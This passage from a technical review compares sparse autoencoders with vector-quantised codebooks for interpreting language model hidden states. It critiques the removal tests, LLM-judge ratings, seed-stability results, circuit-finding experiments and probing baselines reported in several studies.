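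Averaging hidden states is also an unusual way to use an SAE. Each latent already has a direction, but the averaging discards it, along with the latent's strength and all the weaker latents. The SAE then only sorts tokens into groups, so the comparison is between two clusterings, one with 400 groups fitted to the task's own texts and one with up to several thousand groups from an SAE trained on general text. Using the top five latents splits AG News into 176,251 groups on Qwen, which leaves few tokens for each average. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the SAE a complementary comparison instead of a baseline.

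Setting latents to zero is closer to normal practice, but it can bias the comparison in the SAE's favour. Rebuilding the hidden state from the remaining latents also adds the SAE's reconstruction error, which alone may change the prediction. On AG News with Gemma, removing one latent changed confidence by 0.197, and removing five changed it by only 0.229. Reconstruction error would produce this pattern if it caused much of the change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by first running the model with the complete SAE reconstruction, then measuring how much worse it gets when one latent is set to zero. It reports separately how much inserting the SAE degrades the model.

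#### How many concepts appear in the test data

Yu and colleagues also report an "active rate", which on AG News with Qwen is 89% for VQLC and 38% for the top SAE latent. They take this to mean that SAE features are active on fewer test examples. However, the published rates correspond to whole numbers of concepts (355 of 399 codes and 688 of 1,834 latents), so they appear to measure the share of each method's concepts that occurs anywhere in the test data. That share will usually be lower for a method with more concepts, and here the SAE had almost twice as many concepts in use.

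#### VQLC and ordinary clustering

The paper's main baselines are K-means and hierarchical clustering. VQLC caused the largest change in confidence in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, including five of the six with Llama 2 7B or Qwen2.5-3B. On RoBERTa, all three methods were within 0.02 of one another on every dataset, so the trained encoder and decoder added little over plain clustering there.

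Three language models also ranked the methods' concepts as explanations of 50 predictions in each setting. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. The rankings included no SAE concepts, so they cannot be used to compare codes with latents.

### CLVQ-VAE and SAEs trained on the same texts

Garg and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same data as CLVQ-VAE, whereas the training data differed between methods in the VQLC comparison. Their main SAE, like CLVQ-VAE, predicts a later layer from an earlier one. They also trained a single-layer version of each method that reconstructs the earlier layer. The SAEs have 24,576 to 65,536 latents, depending on the model, and the codebooks have 400 codes.

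For each text, they used an attribution method to find the token that contributed most to the model's prediction, looked up that token's unit, and removed the unit's direction from a vector representing the whole text. They removed one direction for the codebooks and the directions of the ten strongest latents for the SAEs. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Before removal | CLVQ-VAE | Single-layer codebook | Cross-layer SAE | Single-layer SAE | Clustering |
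|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ERASER | 87.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 43.6 | 22.2 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 91.2 | 61.3 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 72.8 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 32.8 | 13.3 | 38.8 |
| BERT, ERASER | 82.5 | 53.1 | 76.2 | 46.6 | 73.7 | 77.6 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 90.0 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 75.8 |
| BERT, AG News | 74.6 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 33.4 | 26.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, ERASER | 90.5 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
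| Llama 2 7B, Jigsaw | 84.3 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, AG News | 89.0 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ERASER | 87.3 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Jigsaw | 83.1 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AG News | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 75.4 |

Accuracy before removal varied slightly between runs, so an SAE figure just above the first column does not mean that the removal helped.

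Removing the CLVQ-VAE code gives the lowest accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, more than any other method. CLVQ-VAE beats the cross-layer SAE in 10 settings, including all six with Llama and Qwen, where accuracy after removal is 14.5 points lower on average. The SAE clearly wins the other two, both on BERT. On AG News, for example, removing the SAE's directions cuts accuracy to 33.4%, compared with 64.9% for the CLVQ-VAE code.

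The single-layer codebook also beats the single-layer SAE in 10 of 12 settings, so the codebooks' advantage here does not depend on predicting a later layer.

On Llama and Qwen, removing one, five or ten of the SAE's latents has almost no effect. The researchers repeated the test with a TopK SAE (k = 32) and again found changes close to zero, apart from a 16% fall in accuracy for Qwen on Jigsaw. They suggest that SAEs split concepts among many latents, so no small group matters much. Another possible explanation is that the test removes more from a codebook than from an SAE.

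### Why the test favours a single vector

With k = 1, a single code has to represent the whole hidden state, so removing its direction removes most of the vector. In the worked example with x = (1.4, 0.8), the active code is d₂, and projecting d₂ out of x removes 98% of x's squared length.

In the SAE with two active latents, d₂ also belongs to the strongest latent. Garg and colleagues remove an SAE latent by projecting out its encoder row, because the row lies in the same space as the earlier layer's hidden state. The row for d₂ points along the second axis, so projecting it out removes only 25% of the squared length. Setting that latent to zero, as Yu and colleagues do, would subtract 4/3 d₂ from x and remove 96%. A unit's importance therefore depends on how it is removed. In a real SAE with 50 active latents, each latent usually accounts for a much smaller part of the hidden state than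 here.

#### The part that all codes share

Hidden states in a layer usually have a large average, which every code in a k = 1 codebook has to include. A code's effect may therefore come partly from this average rather than from anything specific to the concept. An SAE can put the average into its constant vector, which doesn't change when latents are removed.

Garg and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two. They removed the direction of a different code used elsewhere in the data, favouring codes far from the right one. The table below, calculated from their accuracies, shows how much of the original fall in accuracy remained when they removed the wrong code's direction instead.

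| Model | ERASER | Jigsaw | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 32% | 8% | 70% |
| BERT | 16% | 24% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 72% | 130% |

The researchers emphasise that the right code did more damage than the wrong one in 8 of 9 settings. This is good evidence that codes carry some specific information, especially on BERT. But on Qwen, the wrong code did about two-thirds as much damage as the right code on two datasets, and more on the third. Qwen is also one of the two models on which the SAEs seemed to fail completely, so the codebook's lead there probably comes largely from what its codes have in common. The researchers did not report this control for Llama.

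The similarity between codes fits this explanation. The average cosine similarity between two codes was 0.91 for RoBERTa on AG News and about 0.7 for Qwen, but only 0.31 to 0.60 for BERT.

The choice of text vector adds to the problem for Llama and Qwen. BERT and RoBERTa have a special token that represents the whole text, but for the other two models the researchers average the hidden states of all the tokens. Averaging over a long review dilutes a latent that is active on one important word but fully preserves the shared part of the hidden states.

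#### Accuracy below chance

Removing CLVQ-VAE's concept lowers the probe's accuracy for RoBERTa on ERASER to 5.9%. A probe with no information about sentiment would get about half the reviews right, so the removal does more than delete information.

For example, suppose the probe classifies a review as positive if the first number in the review's hidden state is larger than the second. Removing the direction (1, 0) from a positive review's hidden state of (3, 2) leaves (0, 2), which the probe classifies as negative even though it had no training examples in that region. A fall from 50% to 6% therefore does not mean that the concept was more complete or more interpretable.

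#### Information that bypasses the codes

In the single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE, the decoder could in principle copy its output from the unquantised hidden states it receives, without using the codes. The codes would still form reasonable clusters because K-means sets their starting positions.

Garg and colleagues tested CLVQ-VAE without this bypass in nine settings, and removing a concept had a smaller effect in seven of them. On ERASER with BERT, accuracy after removal was 75.6% without the bypass and 53.1% with it. The codes were also more alike without the bypass in eight settings. The researchers conclude that the bypass helps the codebook learn distinct concepts.

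Without the bypass, CLVQ-VAE still beats the cross-layer SAE in six of the nine settings, down from seven. All three losses are on BERT. The bypass therefore does not explain the codebook's lead in the removal test.

#### Late layers and simple labels

Both studies use layers near the end of the model, where the hidden states already reflect the answer. BERT and RoBERTa had also already been fine-tuned on each task. A code can therefore do well by representing a class or part of one. In the two-class tasks, 60% to 76% of the tokens in an average code came from texts with the same label, compared with 50% by chance.

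Earlier layers gave less consistent results. When Garg and colleagues used layers 4 and 8 of RoBERTa on ERASER, removing the concept raised the probe's accuracy from 54% to 71%. With layers 0 and 4, most probes were at chance even before the concept was removed, so the test was uninformative. Neither study covers open-ended text generation, where a hidden state has to support far more distinctions than those between four news topics.

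### What judges and readers made of the concepts

Removing a unit shows whether it matters, but not whether a person can understand it. Garg and colleagues had four language models rate how well each method's concept explained a prediction, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Method | Mean rating | Pairwise comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 1.89 | 66.7% |
| Single-layer codebook | 1.82 | 44.4% |
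| Cross-layer SAE | 1.80 | 44.4% |
| Clustering | 1.68 | 44.4% |

CLVQ-VAE and the SAE differ by 0.09, about a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. All the averages are below 2 ("fair"). The 66.7% is the share of head-to-head comparisons between average ratings that CLVQ-VAE won, although the abstract describes it as the share of comparisons in which judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first. The judges agreed strongly on Jigsaw (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) and weakly on AG News (0.23).

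Some details of the procedure put the SAE at a disadvantage. The judges saw training tokens grouped by a single latent, and a unit with no such tokens automatically received a rating of 1, which is more likely with tens of thousands of latents than with 400 codes. CLVQ-VAE also started from different codes in the two evaluations, set by ordinary K-means for the removal test and by spherical K-means for the judges. Each method did better on that kind of test in the researchers' own experiments. The small lead in the ratings is therefore even less convincing, and the two sets of results come from different codebooks.

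The human study produced a larger difference, but compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative, without seeing the review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. They also agreed with one another more often and felt more confident with CLVQ-VAE. These results are encouraging for using codebooks to show people what drives a classifier, but nobody has run the same study with SAE latents.

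### Finding circuits with discrete codes

Researchers have also used discrete units to find circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. A standard example of such a task is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Ann and Tom met, Ann gave the book to" with "Tom". Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 small do this.

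An informal experiment in 2024 used a VQ-VAE to try to recover the circuit. The VQ-VAE converted GPT-2's residual stream into a sequence of 13 codes, one for each stage of the model. A decision tree trained on these codes distinguished prompts that require the task from similar ones that don't with 100% accuracy. However, the most informative code, in the last layer, seemed to mean only that the next word should be a name.

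The experimenter then gave separate codes to the output of each attention and MLP block, cut the codebook to 32 codes, and used prompts that were harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 89%, but the most informative code was now in an attention layer that contains heads known to suppress the repeated name. The method found several of the circuit's layers but missed others, and it could not identify individual heads. A similar procedure on the raw hidden states matched the known circuit less well. The experiment did not include an SAE.

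O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used SAE latents in much the same way and worked with individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output over the prompt and trained an SAE with 200 latents on only ten prompts, five that require the task and five that don't. They kept only the index of the strongest latent, which gave each head one code per prompt.

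A head's score is the share of its codes that appear only in prompts requiring the task. If a head uses codes 3, 17 and 40 on those prompts and codes 3 and 52 on the others, two of its four codes (17 and 40) are unique to the task, so the score is 0.5. Heads with high scores go into the circuit. A second version finds connections between heads by counting pairs of codes that occur together in two heads.

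O'Neill and Bui compared their method with three existing ones on identifying indirect objects, completing a year so that it is later than a given year, and completing Python documentation. Their method ranked the true parts of the circuit at least as well as the others in every case except connections in the Python task, and it usually took less than 15 seconds. On the indirect-object task, they also ran GPT-2 with only the chosen heads working normally and measured how strongly it preferred the right name.

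| Heads working normally | Number | Preference for the right name (difference in logits) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 144 | 3.55 |
| Circuit found by hand | 26 | 4.11 |
| Circuit found with discrete codes | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads outside that circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

The 40 heads are enough for the task, although the circuit found by hand does better with fewer. One weakness is that O'Neill and Bui chose the cut-off for the 40-head circuit by how well the result matched the known answer. Someone studying a new task would have no known answer to compare against, though the best cut-off was similar for two of the tasks. The method also needs carefully matched prompts, and they acknowledge that the codes may not be easy to interpret.

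The experiment shows that a head's strongest latent can be informative without its strength, but there was no version that kept the strength, so we can't conclude that discarding it helped. O'Neill and Bui write that it would be interesting to see whether replacing the SAE in their method with a VQ-VAE improves the results, but they did not try it.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would fit both methods to the same hidden states from the same texts, with the same number of units. SAEs can be small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with 5 to 50 latents to sort the sentences of a model's reasoning into types. An SAE with 400 latents would therefore be a suitable comparison for VQLC.

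An SAE and a codebook cannot match in both active units and bits if the SAE's strengths carry information. The table gives approximate figures for 1,024 units, with 5 bits for each SAE strength.

| What is equal | Codebook | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | k = 8, 65 bits | k = 8, 105 bits |
| Bits, with fewer active latents | k = 8, 65 bits | k = 5, 68 bits |
| Bits, with more active codes | k = 14, 104 bits | k = 8, 105 bits |

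A study would need at least two of these rows. Comparing at equal k isolates the effect of graded strengths, while comparing at equal bits shows whether those strengths are worth the bits they use. Existing comparisons are far from matching either. One of VQLC's 400 codes carries at most 8.6 bits, while an SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 50 can describe a hidden state with roughly 900 bits, even if each strength is stored in only 7 bits. Reducing that SAE to its top latent discards nearly all of this information.

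Matching bits alone would not be enough, because Mencattini and colleagues' definition of rate ignores the size of the decoder. Two codes with the same number of bits can also differ in quality. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) compared image compressors that use either many codes from a small codebook or half as many codes from a codebook whose size is the square of the small one's. Both use the same number of bits, and their errors were similar but not identical.

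In work on compressing model weights, *Activation-Weighted Seeded Residual Coding for Low-Bit LLM Weight Repair* (2026) compares several methods of correcting the errors from rounding a language model's weights to 4 bits, with exactly 49,245,876 bytes for each method. Over ten runs, a learned codebook gave slightly better next-token predictions than sparse coding, with a perplexity of 7.07 compared with 7.15. Sparse coding did slightly better on a set of six tasks, at 68.2% compared with 67.5%. The sparse method stores corrections to individual weights, so it is not an SAE and the result does not carry over to hidden states. But the comparison shows that differences can be small under a fixed budget, and that which method does better can depend on the measure.

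Both methods should also use the same kind of decoder, preferably a plain sum of the active units, with no path that bypasses them. The number of active units needs to be the same in training and testing. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies one TopK rule to evaluate SAEs from different sources, and acknowledges that some of them were not trained with that rule. Testing an SAE with one active latent when it was trained with 50 is an extreme case of this mismatch.

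The removal test could stay, with some changes. Subtracting the average hidden state before fitting either method would stop codes from gaining an advantage by containing it. The researchers could then remove all the active units or measure how far each removal moves the hidden state, and compare the effect with that of an equally large move towards another unit. A random direction is a weak control because, in 768 dimensions, it contains on average about 0.1% of a vector's squared length. Measuring next-token loss on ordinary text and at several depths would show whether the results extend beyond classification.

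As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison between an SAE and a codebook on a language model's hidden states. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) counts an SAE's bits as the number of active latents times the bits needed to encode each one's index and strength, but acknowledges that it has no vector-quantised baseline at the same rate. Quirke and colleagues come closer by comparing binary TopK units with graded ones at the same number of units and the same k, though not the same number of bits. Compute is not much of an obstacle, since VQLC trains in minutes and an SAE with 400 latents would have fewer parameters than VQLC's encoder.

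## Tests of stability and comparison with simple baselines

Removing a unit can show that a prediction depends on it, but not that a second training run would find the same unit. To test that, researchers can repeat the training from different random starting numbers (a different random seed) and look for the same units. They can also check whether something simpler does as well, such as a probe trained directly on the hidden states or an SAE with random parts. Researchers have now run many such tests on SAEs but very few on codebooks.

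### SAE latents across random seeds

Early results suggested that SAEs learn similar features across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to a change of seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe earlier work on GPT-2 in which over 90% of latents appeared in both of two runs. The SAEs in that GPT-2 work were fairly small and used a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

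Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so they first paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize the average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction had the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in one run had no match in any of the other eight.

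Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to fragments of words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs scored better.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They looked only at decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that an average latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ, so this does not contradict the lower figures. They also compared SAE designs:

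| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. With TopK, stability falls as k rises, as Paulo and Belrose also found. More training reduced the share of latents that almost never recur until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

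Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents did much more harm to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions than removing sets of unstable ones. The unstable sets were four times as large, to make up for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling more than meaning. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

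Latents that differ between runs may be different ways of describing the same subspace. In a simulation with 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was partly recoverable. GPT-2 shows a weaker version of this pattern. Its unstable directions span largely overlapping subspaces in different runs, but these subspaces have an effective size of 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, so they are much less specific than a plane.

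### Codebooks across random seeds

The available stability figures for language-model codebooks cover scores but not the codes themselves. Yu and colleagues trained VQLC, their 400-code method for frozen models, with three seeds. In eight of the nine settings in their main results, the effect of removing a concept varied between seeds by 0.004 or less. The exception was Jigsaw on Qwen, with a spread of 0.016.

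This is good evidence that repeating the training will produce an equally good codebook, but it doesn't show that the codebook will contain the same concepts. Two codebooks could divide the hidden states differently and still perform equally well. Similarly, SAEs trained with the same settings in the seed studies reconstruct hidden states about equally well, but many of their latents differ.

K-means is the natural simple baseline for a codebook with one active code. It scored higher than VQLC in three of the nine settings, and VQLC's lead on Jigsaw with Qwen (0.168 against 0.157) is smaller than the variation between seeds. The clear gains are on Llama 2 7B, where VQLC scored more than twice as high as K-means on all three datasets. Even there, the language models that judged the concepts ranked K-means higher on AG News, with an average rank of 1.19 against 2.08 for VQLC, where 1 is best.

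### Why neither objective has a unique solution

K-means and similar methods can settle on a poor codebook, depending on where the codes start. In the bottleneck example, the four contexts have hidden states (0, 0), (0, 1), (5, 0) and (5, 1), and the codebook has two codes. If the codes start near the left and right pairs, they settle at (0, 0.5) and (5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. If they start at (2.5, 0) and (2.5, 1), each code is already the average of the points nearest to it, so neither moves and the error stays at 6.25. With 400 codes, there are far more poor arrangements where the method can stop.

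Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the differences between SAE seeds to a loss with many local optima. Different sets of SAE directions can also have exactly the same loss, and more training would not break the tie. In the worked example, x = (1.4, 0.8) equals 1/3 d₁ + 4/3 d₂ and also 1.4 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). If all the hidden states lie between d₁ and d₂, a TopK SAE with two active latents has zero error with either pair of directions. An L1 penalty breaks the tie because the strengths add up to 1.67 with d₁ and d₂ and 2.2 with the other pair. This may partly explain why SAEs trained with that penalty are more stable across seeds.

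A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's directions are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial hidden states with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

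The answer also depends on the data's scale. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, stretched some directions of artificial data up to 100 times as much as others, which loses no information. Squared error then gives the most stretched direction 10,000 times the weight of the least stretched one. Undoing the stretch before training raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91. When they generated the features in the stretched space instead, undoing the stretch made recovery worse, so no scaling is right for all data. Codebooks are also sensitive to scale. Multiplying the second coordinate of the four contexts by ten changes the best grouping from left and right to top and bottom.

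### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If SAEs converged on one true list of features, a larger SAE should contain the latents of a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The researchers tested the last two properties on eight GPT-2 SAEs, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

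One test of completeness moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Different random seeds alone probably don't explain so many unmatched latents, since earlier work on similar SAEs found over 90% overlap between seeds. Adding unmatched latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where that latent was active than on other inputs.

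The remaining latents mostly duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so adding them counted it twice and made the reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues had to substitute them for the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE. The substitution was often not one for one, because some latents had split, as in the feature splitting described earlier, and others resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once. A larger SAE thus keeps most of what a smaller one represents, but sometimes divides it into latents differently.

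A second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", was trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents to test whether those latents can be broken down. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's units picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the units explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the latents are not just sums of simpler ones.

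There is no equivalent test for codebooks. Garg and colleagues counted the codes in use at different codebook sizes, but these counts do not show whether the concepts in a small codebook also appear in a larger one.

### Plain probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They also trained five standard classifiers directly on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B. They then picked whichever method did best on validation data for each task. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and the results were slightly worse on average than when they picked from only the standard classifiers.

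SAE probes didn't help when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English prompts, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on French translations of those prompts.

The choice of baseline also affected how often SAE probes won. They won on 2.2% of tasks when they used each latent's strength at the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest strength anywhere in the text. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a suitable way to use the whole text.

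These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as a general replacement for probes, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a small advantage, and a plain probe can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Codebooks haven't been tested on this scale. Quirke and colleagues compared binary units with graded ones on probing tasks, but comparing codes with probes on the full hidden state would be a harder test, because a single code carries so little information.

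### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. An SAE lists concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. Their examples include finding which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, and which ones a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. They are responding to the pessimism that followed the probing results, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

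*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a latent for ungrammatical text whose activations did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels turned out to be doubtful, and the majority verdict of three language models differed from 25% of them. Logistic regression on the hidden states could find the same errors, but the researchers only thought to look for them after noticing the latent's mismatch with the labels.

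We find the argument reasonable, and it makes the lack of a unique solution less serious. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can test this on new headlines, whichever seed produced the latent. Instability is still a problem because a single SAE will miss concepts that another run would have found. Anyone using SAEs for discovery should probably train several.

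The argument does not depend on graded strengths, though. Codebooks and K-means also find concepts without labeled data, so they are a fairer baseline for discovery than a probe.

### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs need to learn their directions. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents. The probing score uses the single best latent for each concept, and chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

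| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder rows | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents were also nearly as accurate for the version that stays close to random directions (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90). The researchers conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

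That conclusion seems right, but it is too strong to say that random baselines "match" trained SAEs, because no single baseline does well on every task. The version that is best at probing is poor at editing, and vice versa. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. With a random decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active, and people interpret a latent by looking at when it is active. In the version kept close to random directions, each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions.

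Seed stability can distinguish cases that score alike on these measures. If two runs start from unrelated directions and both stay within that limit, latents that learn the same feature will have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the 0.7 needed for a match. Yet about half the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE recur in nearly every run, so normal training must move many of them beyond the limit. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of those latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

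A comparable baseline for codebooks would be easy to build. One could use 400 randomly chosen hidden states as codes, without training them, and compare the resulting concepts with those of VQLC. Garg and colleagues tried random starting codes, but then trained them.

### Codes in a game world

The study most critical of codebooks comes from reinforcement learning. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examines the agent IRIS in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS learns a world model, a network that predicts how its environment will change. It converts each image of the environment into several codes from a codebook of 512, and a transformer predicts the codes that come next.

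For each code, the researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a chosen part of a network. They cut out the highlighted regions and used an image classifier to measure how similar each code's cut-outs were to one another. Most codes were barely more consistent than random cut-outs. A handful corresponded to something recognisable, such as stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory. Some codes had several distinct clusters of cut-outs. The training also doesn't guarantee that only one code will represent a given object.

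The measurement has three weaknesses. The researchers dropped the 90% of highlights that were blank, so the results describe only a small part of the codes' use. The classifier had been trained on ordinary photographs, not on images from a game with simple graphics. The highlights for a code tended to fall in the same part of the image, so a code that represents a location could look inconsistent when judged by what appears there.

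The numbers are therefore weak evidence about language models, but part of the explanation still applies. Eaton and colleagues point out that IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes, and that every code can draw on the whole image. Nothing forces one code to represent one object. Similarly, attention gives each token's hidden state information about the preceding text, and a codebook with several active codes can spread a concept over all of them. An SAE can also spread a concept over its active features.

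The argument applies less directly to the networks of Tamkin and colleagues, which are trained to predict the next token, and many of their codes did match simple patterns in text. It is also weaker for VQLC, where a single code has to represent the whole hidden state. The Crafter study tests whether a code keeps one meaning within a trained model, not whether a second run would produce the same codes.

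### Whether discreteness helps

In theory, discreteness could make units either more or less stable. When only one code is active, each code is best placed at the average of the hidden states assigned to it, so two solutions can differ only in how they group the hidden states. This rules out ties like the one between the two pairs of directions above. When several codes are active, different sets of codes can produce the same sums. For example, if a codebook adds one code from each of two lists, adding a vector to every code in one list and subtracting it from every code in the other leaves all the sums unchanged.

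Getting stuck may be a bigger problem for codebooks, because a code is either chosen or not, whereas an SAE latent can change its strength gradually while it is active. Discreteness also doesn't help if a feature varies continuously around a circle, since rotating all the codes by the same angle gives an equally good codebook.

A direct test would train graded and binary TopK units under the matched conditions described earlier, with perhaps ten seeds each. K-means and VQLC could be compared with an SAE at k = 1. Size and k must be equal because smaller SAEs with fewer active latents are more stable. A codebook of 400 codes could therefore appear more stable than an SAE with 65,000 latents for reasons unrelated to discreteness.

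VQLC picks its first codes from the data by a fixed rule, which could make its runs agree more than they would from random starts. To compare stability fairly, researchers would have to use the same kind of start for both methods.

Matching units by cosine similarity alone would also be misleading, because the codes in a CLVQ-VAE codebook can be so alike that almost any pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. Subtracting the average hidden state first would help here too. Comparing the tokens on which two units are active would avoid the problem, and would also work for retrained networks, whose hidden states may differ between runs. If binary units recurred more often than graded ones under these conditions, without a large loss of accuracy, that would be the first good evidence that discreteness makes units more reproducible.
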